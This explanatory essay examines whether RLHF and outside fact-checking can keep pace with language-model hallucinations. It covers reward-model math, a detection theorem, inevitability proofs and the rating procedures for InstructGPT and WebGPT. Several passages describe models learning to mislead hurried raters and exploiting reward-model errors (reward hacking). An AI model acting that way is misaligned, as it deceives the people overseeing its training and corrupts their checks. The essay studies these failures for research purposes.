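# Can human feedback and other outside fact-checking keep up with language model hallucinations?

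## Hallucinations, outside checking and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. It learns to do this by training on a very large collection of documents. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of the text they produce is fluent and much of it is accurate, but some is false, and the false parts read much like the true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes them as plausible, confidently stated falsehoods.

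The paper's opening example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?", which three models answered in November 2025. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common of several meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's model answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. A diagram in the paper includes "Production Guild of Great Britain" as an answer, alongside "I don't know". A reader who had never heard of the guild could not tell from the wording of the three replies that they were wrong.

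PGGB is an error about the world. Models also make errors about documents that users supply, which need a different check. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), gives an example of each. A model asked to summarise a passage about playing basketball with a friend called Hill renamed the friend Lucas, a mistake that anyone with the passage can see. When asked who was the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, a model named Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona, and nothing in the conversation could be used to check the answer. A summary may also pass one check and fail the other, either by adding a true fact that the document never mentions or by repeating a false claim that the document makes. Errors about the world are harder to check because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, there is no single authoritative source,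 and it is difficult to choose the right reference for a given question.

Outside checking means comparing a model's statement with evidence that does not come from the model, such as a reference book, a web page, a calculator's output or a reader's own knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has for several years been the best-known way to bring people's judgement into training. It trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer.

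### How RLHF works

Developers start from a model that has already learned to predict text. They usually train it further on answers people have written, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing them. They then have the model, or several models, produce two or more answers to the same question, and pay people, called raters, to say which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that raters are asked to compare answers because people find this much easier than writing an ideal one.

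In one of the comparisons they reproduce, the model was asked whether it knew who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer, more polite and more careful in tone. The recorded preference does not show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

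The next step turns many such choices into a reward model, a model that scores new answers in the raters' place. Usually it is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The standard way to fit it assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, given question $x$, depends only on the difference between their scores:

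$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

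The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the result, as Liu and colleagues note. No particular score therefore means "true". If a rater sees two invented expansions of PGGB and picks the better written one, the reward model learns to score that falsehood above the other, and the comparison does not record that both were wrong.

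In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its main title with the survey, writes the goal as an expected reward minus a penalty. With the questions made explicit, it is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

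The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the language model in training, treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and $\max_\pi$ means that training looks for the version of it that makes the whole expression largest.
- $x$ is a question drawn from a collection $\rho$, and $y$ is an answer that the model produces to it.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over questions and answers in the first term and over questions in the second.
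- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large value holds the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

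The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, training without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only by exploiting the reward model's errors. With the penalty, the best attainable model is the old one with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring answers. The odds of one answer against another become the old odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model was equally likely to invent an expansion of PGGB and to reply "I don't know", the reward model scores the invention one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds then move from even to about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the invention. If "I don't know" scored one point higher instead,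 the odds would favour that reply by the same ratio.

The formula has no term for truth. The penalty measures distance from the old model, so the new model incurs no penalty for keeping a falsehood to which the old model already assigned a high probability. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers have also dropped the penalty, citing the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models.

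### Truth, approval and predicted approval

RLHF affects accuracy only through its scores, which are two steps removed from the facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three easily confused quantities: whether the answer is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and the reward used in training, which is normally the reward model's prediction of human judgement.

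Establishing whether an answer is correct usually takes experts working without a time limit, often several to a question, and Wen and colleagues consider this too expensive for large-scale training. Developers therefore collect judgments from individual raters working under time pressure. These raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Even their judgments cost too much to collect for every answer produced during training, so developers use a reward model in place of the raters.

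RLHF optimises only the reward model's score. An answer may raise that score by being true, by looking true to a hurried reader, or by having some feature that the reward model wrongly associates with approval. More comparisons and a better reward model can improve predictions of raters' approval, but even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes about what is true. Reducing those mistakes requires raters with more time, more expertise or access to sources.

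### The argument under test

A common argument runs from the nature of text to the need for such checks:

1. Text alone does not mark which of its statements are false.
2. Signals from inside a model, such as its confidence, indicate truth only so far as someone has validated them against facts.
3. Therefore every remedy for hallucination needs outside checking somewhere.

The first premise has a counterpart in a mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which *Innovation* (2026) describes. In this framework, a "fact" is any statement in the body of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, whether or not that statement is true. Real training collections are a worse guide to the truth because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, text gathered from the web includes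 fabricated and outdated claims. Text does carry some hints about what is true, since accurate statements tend to recur across independent documents and people publish corrections. A model can pick up these regularities, which is presumably part of why models get so much right, but a widely repeated myth has the same statistical profile as a widely repeated fact.

The second premise concerns methods that look for warning signs within the model. Some measure how much probability the model gave to its own words, while others sample several answers and check whether they agree. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reviews both. Methods based on uncertainty need no labelled data to produce a signal, but their performance depends heavily on the threshold the developer sets for raising an alarm, and they often fail when the model is highly confident and wrong. Tests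 of agreement catch some contradictions without outside evidence but struggle with subtle factual errors. Both results support the premise, but it is weaker than it sounds. A developer might validate a confidence signal on a few thousand questions with known answers and then use it on millions of others, as long as those resemble the test set. The argument would still hold, but little outside checking would be needed.

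The conclusion also needs qualifying. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate and could be built without checking any facts, but it would be useless. The conclusion is therefore best read as a claim about remedies that remove false answers while keeping the true ones. Even then, contradictions are a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues quote a reply about the commissioner of the National Basketball Association that begins by calling him Silver and ends by calling him Stern. A program can detect the conflict from the text alone, but finding out which name is right requires a source.

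### Where a check can enter

Surveys often sort remedies by stage of development. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for example, sorts them into data, training and inference (when the model produces an answer). Outside checking can be applied at the same three stages, to the training labels, to the reward, and when the model answers.

People can provide a check through labels, by writing correct answers for the model to imitate or by marking statements as true or false to train a detector. A check can also set the reward in training, as in RLHF, where judgments of the model's own answers make those answers more or less likely. When the model is answering a question, the system can retrieve documents and use them to compose or verify the reply. Labels and rewards cost money once and influence every later answer, but they only shift tendencies and cannot cover events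 that happen after training ends. A check made during answering applies to the specific statement the user will read, but someone has to pay for it each time.

The argument applies to RLHF only if RLHF is how outside checking currently happens. That fairly described the reward stage in 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert describes RLHF at that time as the central piece of a three-step recipe, which used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the final training. Later recipes use more than one kind of feedback. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then added a small stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program tests, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. DeepSeek R1 made that kind of training its main stage and added preference-based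 reward models near the end. In the Manning edition of his book, Lambert adds that AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF as one remedy for hallucination, alongside retrieval and self-checking. Some developers now base rewards on the judgments of language models that use a search engine to label statements true, false or unsupported.

RLHF is thus one of several sources of outside checks. The makers of the leading commercial models have not released full details of their training, so it is not publicly known how much of the checking RLHF still provides. The alternatives also have different limits. A program can check a sum but cannot confirm someone's birthday, and a second language model without access to sources may make the same mistakes as the first.

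### Four senses of scale

Whether any of these checks can scale depends on what grows, which is most simply the volume of statements that need a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats requests for a reward as the scarce resource in training and describes them as the main demand on resources when the reward comes from a human or a verifier. RLHF handles volume well because a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons can score any number of new answers.

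Human feedback also becomes harder to give as models take on specialised work, because fewer people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in medicine and law in which even experts found hallucinations hard to spot. Using a reward model to copy human verdicts faster does not solve this problem.

Errors also become rarer as models improve, which makes a checker's alarms less reliable. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a fifth of all statements are false, about 82% of its alarms are correct. If one statement in a hundred is false, only about 15% are correct, and someone must sort the real errors from the false alarms. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so checkers now operate closer to the second case than they once did.

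In the remaining sense, keeping up means withstanding the pressure of training. A check that works on ordinary answers may fail on answers from a model trained to pass it, because training favours whatever raises the score, including errors the check misses. Wen and colleagues present this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. In their case the measure is human approval, which is a less accurate guide to quality when a model has been optimised to obtain it. Hiring more raters of the same kind does not remove this pressure, since the model can learn to exploit the mistakes they share.

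## The proof that a hallucination detector needs examples labelled false

The argument under test assumes that text alone does not mark which of its statements are false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this assumption in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In most of the cases they consider, a program that has read only true statements cannot tell whether a language model produces false ones, however long it reads. It always can if someone also supplies false statements labelled as false. The theorem is correct, though one of the paper's examples is not. They present the theorem as theoretical support for RLHF, but it supports outside checking in general much better than it supports RLHF.

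### The detection game

The setting adapts a model of learning that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967 to study whether a learner can work out a language from example sentences. Karbasi and colleagues keep the word "language" but use it for a set of true statements. Their game has four ingredients:

- $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all statements, true and false. It may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that its members fit in a numbered list.
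- $\mathcal{L} = \{L_1, L_2, \ldots\}$ is a countable collection of possible worlds. Each $L_i$ contains the statements that would be true in that world, and the detector can look up whether a given statement belongs to a given $L_i$.
- $K$ is the set of statements that are actually true. It is one of the $L_i$, but the detector does not know which.
- $G$ is the set of statements the model can output. The detector can ask whether any particular statement is in it. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$, written $G \not\subseteq K$.

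An imaginary opponent chooses $K$, $G$ and the order in which the detector receives the members of $K$. The opponent may repeat statements but must eventually show every true one. At each step $t$, the detector receives one more true statement, looks up finitely many facts about the $L_i$ and $G$, and outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if, whatever the opponent chooses, there is some step $t^*$ after which all its verdicts are right. This step can be arbitrarily late, and the detector gets no signal that it has passed it.

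The detector judges the model as a whole. A model with one false statement among billions counts as hallucinating, and the detector does not have to identify that statement. Raters and automated checkers, by contrast, judge particular answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open a looser version of the game, in which the detector only has to decide whether the density of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

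### Detecting falsehoods is as hard as identifying the truth

Theorem 2.1 of the paper states that a detector can succeed from true statements alone exactly when a learner could identify $K$ in the limit from the same stream. A learner identifies $K$ in the limit if it eventually guesses the right $L_i$ and never changes that guess.

One half of the proof builds a detector from a learner. The detector runs the learner on the stream and treats the learner's current guess as the truth. At step $t$, it checks whether any of the first $t$ statements in a numbered list of all statements is in $G$ but not in the guessed set. Once the learner has settled on $K$, a model that doesn't hallucinate never sets off an alarm. If a model does hallucinate, and its first false output in the list is number 500, the detector finds it at step 500 or when the learner settles, whichever is later.

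The other half builds a learner from a detector by treating each candidate $L_i$ as a model's output. At step $t$ the learner takes the first $t$ candidates and discards any that lack a statement already shown. It runs the detector on each of the rest and guesses the lowest-numbered one that the detector clears. Let $L_z$ be the first candidate equal to $K$. If an earlier candidate lacks some true statement, the learner discards it once the stream reaches that statement. If an earlier candidate contains all of $K$ and more, it contains a falsehood, so the detector eventually flags it. The detector also eventually clears $L_z$. Since only finitely many candidates come before $L_z$, at some point all these verdicts are final, and the learner guesses $L_z$ from then on.

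Dana Angluin had worked out in 1980 which collections a learner can identify. Each candidate $L_i$ needs a "tell-tale", a finite set $T_i \subseteq L_i$ for which no candidate $L_j$ satisfies

$$T_i \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i.$$

Once the stream has shown all of $T_i$, the learner can guess $L_i$ without risking that the true set is a smaller one inside $L_i$. According to Karbasi and colleagues, very few collections meet this condition.

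The paper illustrates the difficulty with numbers in place of statements. The set $L_i$ contains the multiples of $i$, and the truth is $L_2$, the even numbers. A stream of even numbers never rules out $L_1$, the set of all numbers. The paper concludes that no detector exists for this collection of sets, which would mean that a model could output odd numbers and escape detection.

That conclusion is wrong, because the learner does not have to guess "all numbers", even though it remains possible forever. The learner can instead guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) handles the same family this way. If the stream opens with 12, 8, 20 and 6, the divisor falls from 12 to 4 and then to 2, where it stays. A detector that uses this guess will flag a model that outputs 3. In Angluin's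 terms, the single number $i$ is a tell-tale for $L_i$, because any candidate that contains $i$ contains all multiples of $i$.

A collection from *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) shows the difficulty. One candidate is the set of all integers, and each of the others is missing a single integer. A model that outputs every integer hallucinates if, say, 7 is "false", but not if all integers are "true".

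The opponent can defeat any detector here by showing the other integers one after another and holding back 7. If the detector never outputs "hallucinates", the opponent holds 7 back forever, so 7 is false and the detector is wrong. If the detector does output it, the opponent releases 7 and holds back the next number it has not shown. If this continues forever, the stream contains every integer, so the model does not hallucinate, yet the detector has output "hallucinates" infinitely often. The detector fails because a statement missing from the stream may be false or may not have appeared yet.

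Detection from correct examples alone is impossible only for collections in which some candidate lacks a tell-tale. Later papers sometimes omit this condition of the theorem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that detection is provably impossible for a detector that learns only from correct examples.

### With false examples, detection is always possible

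In Theorem 2.3, the opponent must now present every statement in $\mathcal{X}$, each with a correct label, true or false. Under these rules, a detector exists for every countable collection.

The detector initially classifies the model as clean. Whenever a statement arrives labelled false, the detector checks whether the model can output it. If so, the detector permanently reclassifies the model as hallucinating. A clean model cannot output anything labelled false, so its classification never changes. A hallucinating model can output at least one false statement, which appears in the stream after finitely many steps, so the detector eventually classifies the model correctly.

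Gold had found the same effect for identification. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes his example of a collection that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. No learner can identify every set in such a collection from true examples alone. If the collection has just one infinite set and the learner also gets false examples, it can guess the infinite set until a false example rules that set out. After that, it needs to consider only the finite sets.

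The detector in Theorem 2.3 compares the model's output with a growing list of known falsehoods, and it works because the list eventually includes every falsehood. It doesn't generalise from the falsehoods on the list, and it doesn't use the statements labelled true. A match proves that the model hallucinates, but the absence of a match is only provisional evidence that it doesn't, however many labels the detector has received.

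### Accuracy without a detector

Neither theorem shows that a model needs labelled falsehoods to become accurate. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a related game in 2024, in which a program sees true statements and must produce new true ones. They proved that for any countable collection of infinite sets, some program makes only finitely many errors.

An example with integers shows how this can be easier than detection. Suppose that at each step $t$ the program outputs a whole number larger than $t$ and larger than every number shown so far. If 7 is the false number, the program can output it only before step 7, and everything it outputs afterwards is true. The program never determines which number is false, or whether any of them is.

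A program could avoid errors in this way by saying very little. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) notes that the original algorithm sometimes covers only a vanishing fraction of the true statements. A later algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half of them for every countable collection. No program can guarantee more, because it may not repeat the examples, which could make up the other half. Panigrahi and colleagues also show that guarantees can fail for uncountable collections. For any error rate above zero, they construct an uncountable collection on which no program can guarantee a lower rate. For another collection, there is always some truth and some stream on which a given program never produces a correct statement.

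The detection theorem therefore does not show that every remedy for hallucination needs outside checking. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, however, the program receives only true statements. Karbasi and colleagues assume the same for their detector, so bad data cannot explain their negative result. The assumption removes much of the difficulty for a program that generates text. A developer who wanted to remove every falsehood from web text would have to check it against something else.

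### From the theorem to RLHF

Karbasi and colleagues call expert feedback, especially negative examples, "critical and fundamentally necessary" for detection, and they write that their results help explain why RLHF has proved indispensable. But they prove only that true statements alone are not enough for many collections, and that a complete set of correct labels is enough. Neither proof requires the labels to come from people, so a calculator or a reference book would work as well, provided it was right.

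RLHF is also not a detector, since its purpose is to change what the model says. The closest practical counterpart to Theorem 2.3 is a classifier trained on sentences marked true or false, such as the one by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that the paper cites. Their classifier takes a language model's internal states as input.

A bigger gap is that the theorem needs a label on each statement, while RLHF usually collects comparisons between answers. Suppose raters never prefer a false statement to a true one, and choose on style when both are true or both are false. If they rank statement $s_1$ above $s_2$, $s_2$ above $s_3$, and so on, it could be that only $s_1$ to $s_4$ are true, or that $s_5$ is true as well. A model that outputs exactly those five statements hallucinates in the first case but not in the second, and no further comparisons of this kind will show which case is real. Raters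 could solve the problem by also marking single answers as false.

In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which the learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one of each pair is true, but not which one. For collections of infinite sets, a learner can identify strictly fewer collections from such pairs than from true statements alone, even when the data contain no errors. Li and colleagues point out that a comparison of the form "x is better than y" is different because it ranks one item above the other. RLHF's comparisons also rank answers, but they don't guarantee that one answer is true and the other false.

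The theorem also assumes a stream that eventually labels every statement, whereas a reward model has to generalize from a limited sample of rated answers to answers that no rater saw. The detector in Theorem 2.3 never generalizes this way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a reward model will do it well.

### Wrong labels and the number of labels

The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, but raters make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong. Suppose that all integers are true, that each receives one label, and that the label on 7 wrongly marks it as false. The stream is then identical to the correct stream for a world in which 7 is false. A model that outputs every integer hallucinates only in that second world, so no detector can be right in both. The guarantee for every countable collection therefore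 fails if even one label may be wrong. Labelling each statement many times would restore the guarantee if raters usually got each statement right and erred independently, because the majority label would eventually be correct. It would not correct a misconception that most raters share.

*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) mentions 1994 work by Jain on a related game, identification from streams with infinitely many errors, where the density of errors is limited. Li and colleagues found a harsher result for their unordered pairs. For some collections, a learner can cope with a finite number of corrupted pairs, but if the number may grow without limit, even as slowly as $\log\log n$ for $n$ pairs, any two candidates can produce the same stream. With natural logarithms, that rate allows fewer than three errors in the first million pairs. The opponent in this game places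 the errors where they do most damage, so the result does not apply to raters who err at random. The result also concerns identification, and neither paper settles the question for detection.

Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many labels detection takes. In the worst case no fixed number is enough, because the opponent can delay the model's only false statement past any given number of labels. Results for narrower families may be more useful. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise*, counted the examples needed for generation. For regular languages (a simple class of formal languages) and two other families, a finite amount of noise adds only a linear term to that number, and feedback can sometimes reduce it exponentially. For context-free languages, a richer class, no algorithm can compute the bounds. No comparable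 count exists yet for detection.

Detectors in practice need far fewer labels than the theorem's unlimited stream, because developers test them on the same kind of material that they trained them on. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on growing portions of HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1:

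| Labelled examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| about 2,100 | 0.01 |
| about 5,300 | 0.70 |
| about 10,500 | 0.82 |
| about 21,000 | 0.95 |

Classifiers that read a model's internal activations can need even fewer labelled examples. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that two such classifiers nearly reached their best performance with 250 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A third classifier did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500.

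Each of these figures holds for only one benchmark, and *PARALLAX* warns against applying them to others. Some detectors rely on variation in a model's activations, which tends to be high when the model is guessing at something it does not know. The false answers on TruthfulQA are mostly myths that the model repeats confidently, with low variation. One variance-based method therefore did worse than chance there. A developer who had validated the method on obscure facts would have been wrong to expect it to work on myths.

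Wrong labels also do harm in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that they hurt detectors fine-tuned on a whole training set more than detectors given a few examples in the prompt. Errors in the test labels also distorted the results. When language models had supplied those labels, detectors based on language models appeared to be better than they were.

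### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some papers make the stronger claim that no training can remove hallucination altogether. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved a version of this claim for an idealised world where each question $s$ has exactly one correct answer $f(s)$ and a language model is any program that always produces an answer. The model hallucinates if it still gets some question wrong no matter how much it trains on correct question-and-answer pairs.

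The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list all the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, as $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \hat h_2, \ldots$, and all the questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. If we define the correct answer to each question $s_i$ to differ from the answer $\hat h_i$ gives, every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we instead define the correct answer to $s_i$ to differ from the answers of all the models from $\hat h_0$ to $\hat h_i$. Model $\hat h_k$ is then wrong on every question from $s_k$ onwards.

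The proof fixes the models first and then constructs a truth that they get wrong. It therefore shows that for every model there is a possible world in which it errs, but not that it errs about capitals or birthdays in this one. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. They also name tasks that are too demanding for models with limited running time, such as listing every string of length $n$ over two characters, of which there are more than a million when $n = 20$. But most of the hallucinations in the previous section concern facts that a model could easily store, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability.

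The theorem does not apply to a model that never answers. It also does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from a search engine, a database or another outside tool, because it covers only models that learn from question-and-answer pairs. The paper describes such tools as potentially effective but calls their ability to scale to real tasks an open problem. The result is compatible with the argument under test because it limits only what a model can do without outside checks.

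Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They object to the practical conclusion, because infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question number $i$ with probability $(1/2)^i$, for $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. A model that is wrong on every question after number 20 makes infinitely many errors, yet users see an error less than once in a million questions. Under Karbasi and colleagues' definition, that model still hallucinates.

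Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the truth is and however users choose their questions. The model in their proof memorises every question and answer from training, repeats the stored answer when a question recurs, and otherwise returns an empty reply. With enough data, the training data includes almost every question that users are likely to ask.

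One assumption behind this result is that the amount of training data grows exponentially with the length of the questions covered. With an alphabet of 27 characters there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires more training examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues say that such sizes are unavoidable without assumptions about the structure of language, and that realistic assumptions would reduce them. They intend the theorem to rebut the claim that diagonal arguments explain the errors of real models, and it does not have to be practical to do that.

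The other assumption is that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call the requirement on answers strong, and add that it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable. Even with this weaker requirement, their method depends on outside checking of the training data. The memoriser cannot generalise, so the checked answers would have to cover nearly every question that users ask.

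## InstructGPT and WebGPT: human raters without and with sources

The detection theorem assumes correct labels, but human raters often do not know whether an answer is true. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT saw answers without sources, while raters for OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite saw answers with quotations from web pages.

All three systems ran on GPT-3 or Gopher, language models much weaker than today's, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current products. The systems are still useful for comparing what raters can do with and without sources.

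### InstructGPT: ranking answers without sources

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' and how well they responded to delicate requests, but not how well they checked facts.

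For each prompt, a rater read between four and nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7 for quality, ticked boxes for particular faults and then ranked them all. Ranking produces many comparisons from a few answers, with six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. The reward model learned only from these pairs. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and OpenAI collected only one opinion on most comparisons to save money. A second rater would have disagreed with roughly a quarter of the training data.

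The published instructions define a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead. A summary should not add details missing from the original, and an answer should not assert clear falsehoods about the world. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise instead of replying that the reason is "not totally clear".

Those instructions come from the final evaluation, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. The same team put helpfulness first when producing the training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and explain that the alternative would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request. When producing that data, a rater choosing between a useful answer with one doubtful detail and a cautious, thinner one had some reason to prefer the useful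 one, so even with perfect raters, the reward would have measured something other than truth.

OpenAI measured invented content on closed-domain tasks, in which the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. Summarising an article is an example. Raters found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. The system's announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also reports that InstructGPT makes up facts less often than GPT-3, while conceding that it still does so. The results table that OpenAI published there gives InstructGPT a slightly lower rate, perhaps because the paper pools models of three sizes. The table also covers a model that had only imitated answers written by people:

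| Model | Invented content on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Imitation only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

On supplied texts, the imitation-only model invented information less than half as often as InstructGPT. This complicates the usual account, in which RLHF halved GPT-3's rate of invention. The priority on helpfulness may explain InstructGPT's higher rate, since a fuller summary can seem more helpful than a strictly faithful one. Part of GPT-3's high rate may reflect its tendency to continue a prompt instead of following it. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories.

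Closed-domain tasks are comparatively easy to rate because the supplied text contains every permitted fact, so a careful rater can settle almost every case by reading it. Open questions are harder because the rater has no complete list of facts to check against. If a model names an obscure medieval queen, a rater may search for her and find nothing, but that does not show that the name is wrong. A detector shown only true statements fails for the same reason. Even in closed-domain tasks, raters can overlook things, so the 21% includes only the inventions they noticed.

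For open questions, OpenAI used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Imitation training did not improve scores on it, while InstructGPT scored nearly twice as high as GPT-3. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues also published some failures. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily on the second question because OpenAI had told raters to reward humility. The raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model picked this up.

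### WebGPT: answers with quotations

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave raters sources to check answers against. They trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, and issued one command. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll or quote a passage. The software stored each quoted passage with the page's title and domain name. Once the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it wrote an answer from the question and the stored passages.

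The model first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same tools. Nakano and colleagues then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

The full procedure for a comparison had seven steps:

1. Check that the question makes sense.
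2. Read one answer and its quotations.
3. Rate how trustworthy its sources are.
4. Mark how well the sources support each claim, and whether the claim is relevant.
5. Do the same for the other answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
7. Give an overall verdict.

Raters only had to judge whether each claim was "supported", meaning that either a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. They did not have to research the facts themselves, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

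For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the overall verdict in nine out of ten comparisons. Training used only the overall verdict. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. The ratings they collected included labels on single claims, which are closer than comparisons to what the detection theorem requires, but they found no good use for these labels.

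Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the 16,000 used to train the final reward models took about 2,700 hours. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. If that trend continued, a gain of nine points would take five doublings, or about 85,000 hours of rating. Nakano and colleagues expected quotations to make raters agree more often, but agreement was about 73%, no higher than for InstructGPT. The two tasks differed too much for this to be a fair test of whether quotations improve agreement.

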